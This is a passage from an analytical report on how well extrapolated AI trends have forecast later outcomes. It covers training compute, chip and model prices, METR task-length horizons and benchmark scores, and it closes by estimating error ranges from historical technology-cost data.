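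| April 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 3,900 | 3.4 years | 16 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 4,600 | 3.4 years | 125 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10³¹ | 55,000 | 4.5 years | 3,100 |

The errors look smaller when measured in years, because the trend line is so steep that a one-year delay amounts to a 12-fold error. But at every date in the table, a forecast of no growth would have been closer than the trend line. Some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, which is small compared with these errors.

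*AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling in almost three years, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a Georgetown University policy brief, calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser thought it was clear by then that growth at the 2018 rate could not last long.

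### What the 2018 line rested on

OpenAI's chart included only about 15 models. According to a caption quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI selected well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and had enough information to estimate that compute. This is a reasonable way to find the largest training runs, but it makes the trend's slope sensitive to an extreme model at either end.

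An unrepresentative endpoint, AlphaGo Zero, could explain part of the forecast's failure, but not most of it. If AlphaGo Zero used ten times as much compute as a typical leading model of its day, it would have raised the apparent growth rate over five years by a factor of 1.6 a year, from about 7-fold to 12-fold. A forecast that started from the typical model and used the lower rate would still have been about 150 times too high for July 2025.

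The larger problem was the cost of training. AlexNet's creators trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. When the largest experiment costs so little, a big company can easily spend ten times more the next year. GPT-3 probably cost around $5 million to train, and at the same price per operation, a model on the trend line in May 2020 would have cost about $1.4 billion. Less than two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. The trend line didn't account for budgets, so it could not show how close that limit was.

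### The slower trend that followed

Epoch AI later estimated from a much larger set of models that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. *Trends in AI* (2026), an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, gives an estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the largest language models (90% range fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

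Training compute is still growing mainly because of higher spending. The dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2, which is close to the annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth.

Extrapolating from GPT-4 at fivefold growth a year gives fairly accurate forecasts of the largest training run's compute for more than two years. The forecast for July 2025 is 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 1.7 times the estimate for Grok 4. But Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, when the forecast was 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations, 11 times the estimate. Even with fourfold annual growth, the forecast for that month would have been five times too high.

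The dashboard's growth rate barely reflects this pause because it is an average over the whole period since 2020 and covers only the five largest models. If small new models never enter that group, a year without a record adds no low points to the chart and hardly changes the slope.

Based on public information, the trend has not held through 2026, though it may have continued if companies trained larger models without disclosing them. GPT-5 also used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which is further evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* acknowledges that growth has slowed but predicts that it will return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

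The supply of chips is one limit on the size of training runs. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and using perhaps half of them for three months would leave too few to serve customers and run experiments.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that growth in computing power will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a new chip factory takes four or five years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. If past growth continued, one company would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around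 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The same analysis estimated that OpenAI's total computing power was growing only 2.2-fold a year. If its largest training run grew fivefold a year, that run's share of the total would more than double each year, rising from 10% to 100% in under three years. Epoch AI thought that companies could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their computing power. The record for the largest publicly known training run stopped rising even sooner. It could still catch up with the trend, because *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough in 2026 for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, not far below the trend line.

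### When the data points are guesses

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of progress in the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of its Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many with considerably fewer.

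In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. That guess relied partly on assumptions about what the models cost to run and how efficiently they used the chips. Nesov now suspects the models are about 30% smaller than assumed and were trained on half as much hardware. The training may also have used a number format in which each chip performs half as many operations per second. Halving the original figure twice gives 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is below Kaplan's limit. Each of the earlier assumptions was plausible, but together they made the guess about four times too high.

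An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor does not change the estimated growth rate. Errors that grow over time distort it, and they are likely here because AI companies now publish less about their models than they used to. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year for five years, and the estimate is correct for the first model but three times too high for the last. A line between the two estimates would rise about fivefold a year. Extending that line another five years would give a forecast that starts three times too high and ends nine times too high.

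A modest bias in recent estimates could explain the whole difference between fourfold and fivefold growth. An uncertainty range based on the scatter of the points would not reveal this bias, because the recent points would all be wrong in the same direction. It is unclear how much Kaplan's correction changes Epoch AI's rate, since the largest known run belongs to a different company.

The correction affects another forecast more directly. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That date is only weeks away, but outsiders may not be able to score the forecast if they can't tell whether a Claude model is above the threshold.

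Even with a company's own figures, forecasters would have to decide what counts as training compute. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI raises this example but doesn't settle whether to include that compute. A forecaster who changed the counting rule partway through a series could create a false jump in the trend.

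### Computing power per dollar

The price of AI chips is the closest match to the older cost series. Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by buyers' inflation-adjusted spending on them. Across the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose an average of 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. This means the price of computing fell 33% a year, somewhat slower than the 39% for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data.

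Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. A forecaster who extended the 6% rate from mid-2024 would have expected a 9% improvement by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.4, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.2.

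A longer record would have made the forecast more accurate. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that Nvidia's H100 in early 2023 offered about 13 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 had in 2016, or roughly 45% more each year. Extending that rate from mid-2024 would have given an error of only about 1.4. This is one example based on two chips, but it agrees with the older hindcasts, in which longer estimation windows gave smaller errors.

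Epoch AI's data use the maximum speed on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. They also price Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay to have them made, but Nvidia's at the selling price, which includes a large profit. If Google's share of the market grew, performance per dollar would appear to rise even if no chip improved.

These figures allow a rough version of Wright's law. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most of that capacity is recent, so it is a fair stand-in for cumulative production. Dividing the two growth rates in logarithms gives an exponent of

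−ln(1.49) / ln(3.3) = −0.33

which means that each doubling of capacity goes with a 21% fall in the price of computing. That is close to the 23% for solar modules and the 20% that Wright found for aeroplanes. As with the older series, the exponent alone is no evidence that production caused the fall in price. If capacity grew only twofold a year, Wright's law would predict a rise in performance per dollar of about 26% a year, compared with 49% under a time trend.

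### The price of a fixed level of performance

Model prices have fallen much faster than chip prices. Researchers usually measure the fall in model prices by choosing a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and finding the cheapest model that reached that score at each date.

The most recent estimate is from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the price of a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the decline since 2023. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021.

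Two earlier studies reached different figures. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated annual price falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and score. Later that year, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found falls of about 5-fold to 10-fold for leading models. The differences compound quickly:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Price in two years of work that costs $100 today |
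|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10-fold | $1–$4 |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7–10-fold | $1–$2 |
| Roodman and Bye, all benchmarks | 13-fold | 59 cents |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16–19-fold | 28–39 cents |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 6 cents |
| Epoch AI, slowest and fastest cases | 9–900-fold | $1.23 to about a hundredth of a cent |

The estimates differ partly because the studies measure price differently. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate used the price per token (a short piece of text), while the other two used the cost of running the benchmark. Many newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but an answer takes ten times as many tokens, its cost falls only fourfold.

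Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with technology. Gundlach and colleagues list competition as a cause, along with better hardware and more efficient algorithms, and they analyse freely available models separately to reduce competition's influence. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so some of the decline may come from subsidies. If investors stopped covering those losses, prices could rise even though the technology was no worse.

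None of these rates has been tested as a forecast, but Roodman and Bye's data show how simple extrapolation would go wrong. The price of a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then remove. Extending the initial rate for two years would predict a 5,600-fold fall. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, the actual fall is about 350-fold, and the forecast price is too low by a factor of 16. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that the fastest declines in its data were all recent and might not persist.

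## Trends in AI capability: task length and benchmark scores

Forecasters also extend trends in what AI models can do. The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. Models released since then have improved faster than METR's original trend, and somewhat faster than a steeper trend based only on models from 2024.

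### How METR computes a time horizon

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the AI takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person less than a minute. Most of the others involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity and take between a minute and 30 hours.

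METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks, then took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed 40 minutes and another 90, the task counts as 60 minutes long. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the time. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how quickly the probability of success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

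A model's 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon gives these success rates:

| Human time | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). A later revision of the paper, which includes o3, puts the doubling time at 207 days (95% range: 166 to 240). The original estimate was 212 days, or about seven months, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

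Recent models seemed to be improving faster. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. They had little confidence in the faster rate because they had estimated it from so few models.

### What METR tested before publishing

In one of several checks on the trend, METR removed the shortest tasks and found that growth among models from 2023 to 2025 roughly matched the trend since 2019, though it was about 20% faster. This check is the closest thing in the paper to a hindcast, but it used later models to reproduce earlier progress, so it could not show whether the trend was about to change.

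On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days. METR thought this doubling time might be too short because the benchmark underestimated how long its easiest problems take. It also rated its own longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on less messy ones.

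METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic curve because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings, a problem the adoption forecasts also had.

Kwa and colleagues then extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide, which they calculated by randomly varying the tasks, models and fitting choices 10,000 times. The range did not account for a change in the trend itself, although they said that this possibility and doubts about real-world tasks made up most of their uncertainty. If the faster recent trend continued, the date would probably be in 2027 or even late 2026.

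### The 2025 lines against later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had the longest measured horizon when METR published its trend. Its horizon is 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The table extends both rates from that point, as a random-walk forecast would.

The horizons and 95% ranges up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report of about one work week, which I take to be 40 hours.

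| Model | Date | Measured horizon in hours (95% range) | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 143 days | Slower line late by | Faster line late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5 months | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 months | 1 month |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 7 months | 3 months |
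| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 2.4 | 3.8 | 8 months | 2 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 8 months | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 (5.3–66) | 3.1 | 5.4 | 14 months | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 | 4.2 | 8.4 | at least 13 months | at least 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | about 40 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 16 months | 4 months |

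The last two dates are when METR published its results. The models existed earlier, so both lines were somewhat later relative to them than the table shows. Some of the figures are from before METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026, and some are from after. The correction lowered GPT-5.2's horizon from 6.6 hours to 5.9, too little to affect the comparison.

Both trend lines were too low for every model, but the faster one was always closer. By November 2026, the faster line was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the slower one by a factor of 5. Both were much more accurate than a forecast of no progress, which would have been too low by a factor of 40. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, by contrast, was less accurate than a forecast of no growth.

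These eight comparisons are closer to one test than to eight, because they share a starting point and many tasks. If the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too low, every forecast is too low. But Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

#### Starting a year later gives a different winner

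By February 2026 a forecaster had more data and more growth rates to choose from. *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, listed four rates that month, two from METR and two that the newsletter estimated itself. The table projects each rate forward from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

| Models used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Compared with about 40 hours |
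|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 183 days | 36 hours | 10% too low |
| Since 2023 | 123 days | 61 hours | 1.5 times too high |
| Since 2024 | 100 days | 88 hours | 2.2 times too high |
| Last six months | 45.5 days | 965 hours | 24 times too high |

The slowest rate did best this time, possibly because Opus 4.6's measured horizon was too high. If its true horizon was 8 hours, well inside its range, the rate since 2023 would have given a forecast of 41 hours. So the test doesn't show which of the longer periods was best, but it is strong evidence against the six-month rate. Even with a starting point of 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's range, that rate would have given a forecast more than ten times too high. As in the older cost data, a trend estimated from very few points was unreliable.

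Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 that combined the trend with judgement. The long-run rate implied a task length of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is at the 80th percentile, so the median was too low but the range was reasonable.

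METR's original forecast of a one-month horizon in mid-2029 now looks too late. Faisal reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours, or one month of work, in mid-2027. Even if the doubling time went back to 212 days, they would reach one month around the start of 2028.

### When the measuring stick changes

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its task set, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The estimated doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Over two years, task length would grow 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

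The revision also made the 2025 forecasts look less accurate. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. The faster line would have given 124 minutes for GPT-5, close to the measured value. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, and the faster line gives only 133.

The case for an acceleration was therefore weaker at the time than it looks now. Greenblatt (2025) had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but concluded after GPT-5, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before.

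#### Is an hour always an hour?

On the trend line, every doubling of the time a task takes humans counts as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

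This could have made progress before 2025 look faster than it was, because models were passing through the easy stretch then. Horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, in March 2023, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 174 days. Over the following year they doubled about every 97 days, going by the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, although the end of the easy stretch might have suggested a slowdown. Fithian's result therefore makes the later acceleration harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale.

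The human times are also uncertain. METR counts only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longer often gave up. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's human contractors had a horizon of about 1.5 hours when it was computed the same way as for AI models, even though they were paid for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks much of this gap arose because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

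*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

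### Models outgrow the longest tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and this requires tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 few such tasks were left. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. The tasks therefore couldn't set a tight upper limit on its horizon, which is why the 95% range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

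METR had expected this. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) said in a February progress report that it needed much longer ones. The January revision had already raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the ranges for the best models, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Excluding the very short tasks, 96 of the 162 tasks in the whole set had measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

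In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates the trend to estimate when AI will handle longer software projects, follows METR's rule of leaving models measured above 16 hours out of the fitted line. This removes some very noisy points, but it also excludes models because they scored high, so the line will be too flat if progress is speeding up.

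For some models, METR has relied on other evidence. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, making a small language model train faster (METR, 2026). Such a judgement helps someone decide whether a model is dangerous, but a forecaster can't plot it on the trend line.

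METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer tasks. Most of the human times for the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a week depends on how well researchers can guess the length of work that nobody has timed. If they guessed twice the true length for the longest tasks, its horizon would really be 20 hours. Progress would still have beaten the slower 2025 line, the seven-month trend, by a factor of 2.5, but it would have almost exactly matched the faster one.

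#### Does the trend apply to ordinary work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score nearly all of them, but real work is often less tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models, extrapolated from METR's chart, were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

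Part of this gap may come from whose time is counted. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of a project, and in a small test on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the companies' figures reflect how long an experienced employee would need, the same task would count as much shorter. The 80% threshold also makes a large difference, because no model can reach it at any task length if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or badly described.

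Those explanations alone would not account for a growing gap. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and METR's horizons for that period were extrapolated. But if the difference persists, a forecast could be right about METR's tasks and still badly overestimate how fast AI is taking over ordinary research work.

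The November update also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. The best model was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard. There are too few of these tasks, and the grades are too coarse, to extrapolate a trend yet.

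### Scores that stop at 100%

Most AI benchmark scores are the percentage of questions a model gets right. If the best score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, a straight line would give 100% the next year and an impossible 120% the year after.

Forecasters usually avoid this by working with the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 60% the odds are 1.5 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, so they have grown by a factor of 2.67. Multiplying by the same factor each year gives a forecast that approaches 100% but never reaches it:

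| Year | Straight line | Odds | Score implied by the odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 100% | 10.7 | 91% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 120% | 28.4 | 97% | 3.35 |

The last column gives the logit of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). It rises by the same amount each year, so a forecaster can extend it as a straight line and then convert the result back to a percentage.

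The resulting S-curve has an advantage over the adoption curves because its ceiling is known in advance, although that ceiling may be a little below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. On a multiple-choice test, guessing also sets a floor. With four options the floor is 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

The transform can't recover information that a test doesn't contain. On a 500-question test, five more correct answers raise a score from 98% to 99% and roughly double the odds of a correct answer. A few lucky answers near either end of the scale can therefore change the forecast a great deal.

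### Hindcasts of benchmark scores

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested forecasts based on training compute, using data from eleven families of language models. Owen fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks.

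Near the middle of the scale, an error of 6 points changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3, and an error of 18 points changes them by a factor of about 2.1. Averages are easier to forecast because surprises on different tasks partly cancel out. A forecast of when AI will acquire a particular skill is therefore likely to have a much larger error than the aggregate trend suggests.

Like the tests of Wright's law, Owen's forecasts treated one input as known, in this case compute. A real forecaster would also have to predict compute, which has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes roughly 17 months.

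*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using past data from 38 models. Some methods predict a score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. The paper's own forecasts use release date to predict a model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between the answers of two models, and then use the rating to predict benchmark scores.

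They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best AI agents, which combine a model with software tools designed to get the most out of it, would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They expected models with a simple set of tools to score 54%. That date has passed, and the closest available comparisons are the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the benchmark's leaderboard for models that all use the same minimal tools.

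| Type of agent | Forecast | Actual | Error | Ratio of actual to forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high | 0.6 |
| Simple tools | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low | 2.4 |

The forecast was fairly accurate for the best agents but much too low for agents with simple tools. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two, but it was about 7. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored a new technique, in which models use more computation to reason before they answer.

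#### Joining many tests into one scale

Because good models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, a long trend has to combine several. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a formula much like METR's:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so nobody has to measure C or D directly.

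Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to put scores from different tests on one scale. If an old model scored 70% on an easy test and a new model scored 60% on a hard one, those scores alone don't show how much better the new model is. But if a third model took both tests and scored 95% and 20%, each of the other two can be compared with it. The method doesn't assume that capability grows steadily, so researchers can use the results to check whether it does.

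Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. Epoch AI found that the best models' rate of improvement on the index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Progress may have accelerated again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied progress at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

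If both estimates are right, extending the index's trend from early 2024 would have predicted less than half of the progress made by late 2026, even using the low end of METR's range. The long-run trend in time horizons also fell well behind actual progress. But the index has no natural unit, so what a ten-point gain means depends on the fitted formula. New benchmarks can also change the scale, much as new tasks changed METR's estimate of the doubling time.

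### ARC-AGI-3: a test with no trend to extend

Some benchmarks give forecasters almost no trend to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

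The odds of success therefore rose at least 370-fold in under eight months. The log odds rose by at least 5.9, or about 9 a year, compared with 1 a year in the invented example above.

Nobody could have estimated that rate from the scores at launch. Suppose the best model scored 0.5%, a log odds of −5.3. The score would take more than five years to reach 50% if the log odds rose by 1 a year, but only about seven months if they rose by 9 a year. Scores near zero are compatible with either rate, because on a test with a few hundred items, two early models might differ by a single correct answer.

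Combining tests into one scale doesn't solve this problem. When every model fails a test, Ho and colleagues' formula can't distinguish a test that is far too hard from one that is only slightly too hard but whose scores will rise steeply once models improve. Distinguishing them requires some middling scores.

The way people build benchmarks also makes sudden rises in scores more likely. Kwa and colleagues note that designers often choose tasks because current models struggle with them. The first scores therefore understate the models' general ability, and a fairly ordinary improvement can produce a large jump. A forecaster would probably have done better by checking how quickly scores had risen on earlier tests designed the same way.

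## How far the measured errors carry over to AI trends

AI trend lines are too few and too young to give a reliable error rate, so a forecaster has to guess an error range or borrow one from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a wide but usable range for METR's original trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. Over three years, the trend predicts a 35-fold rise, with a typical error of a factor of 4.5 to 11, which is equivalent to being about one to two years early or late. This range applies only if AI behaves like the technologies in the old data.

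### How the two kinds of data differ

| | Technology costs (53 series) | AI trends |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 to 79 years, median 15 | About six years for task length and training compute, three for model and chip prices |
| Yearly change in the logarithm | 0.01 to 0.84, median 0.07 | 0.4 for computing per dollar, 1.2 for task length, 1.6 for training compute, 2.6 for the price of a fixed test score |
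| What the series measures | Mostly a yearly average, which can rise or fall | Mostly a record, such as the best or cheapest model so far |
| Selection | Whatever someone had published, then only costs that fell significantly | Leading models, on measures that already showed progress |
| Independent cases | Fewer than 53, because many are related chemicals | A few series from the same companies |

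The largest difference is speed. METR's trend rises about 17 times as fast as the median cost in the old data fell, and 1.4 times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell fastest.

Trends in compute, benchmark scores and task length are also not independent. They all depend on the same chips, budgets and researchers, so a cut in investment could slow them all at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that forecasters can be more confident when these trends agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate causes.

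Some AI trends have longer records. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that patents, publications and machine learning benchmarks had grown at roughly constant exponential rates over long periods. However, patents and publications took ten years to double, a drift of 0.07 that matches the median cost series, so their steadiness is weak evidence about quantities that double in months.

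### A range for the seven-month doubling

The calculation uses the formula for a random walk in which part of each year's shock carries over into the next. METR's 2025 trend covered about six years, so the estimation window is m = 6. The forecast horizon is τ = 3 years, and the carry-over is θ = 0.63, the value that matched the old forecast errors.

The drift is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the doubling time in years:

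µ = 0.693 ÷ (7/12) = 1.19

Three years of this drift add 3.57 to the logarithm of task length, which is a 35-fold rise. The error depends on the horizon and the window:

τ + τ²/m = 3 + 9/6 = 4.5

A* = −1.26 + 2.447 × 4.5 = 9.75

standard deviation = K × √(9.75/1.40) = 2.64K

The last input is the volatility K. METR's series is too short for a good estimate, so we can use the relation between speed and volatility in the older technologies. Farmer and Lafond fitted it in two ways, which agree fairly well for slow technologies but not for fast ones:

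log-log fit: K = e^(−0.68) × 1.19^0.72 = 0.57

straight-line fit: K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92

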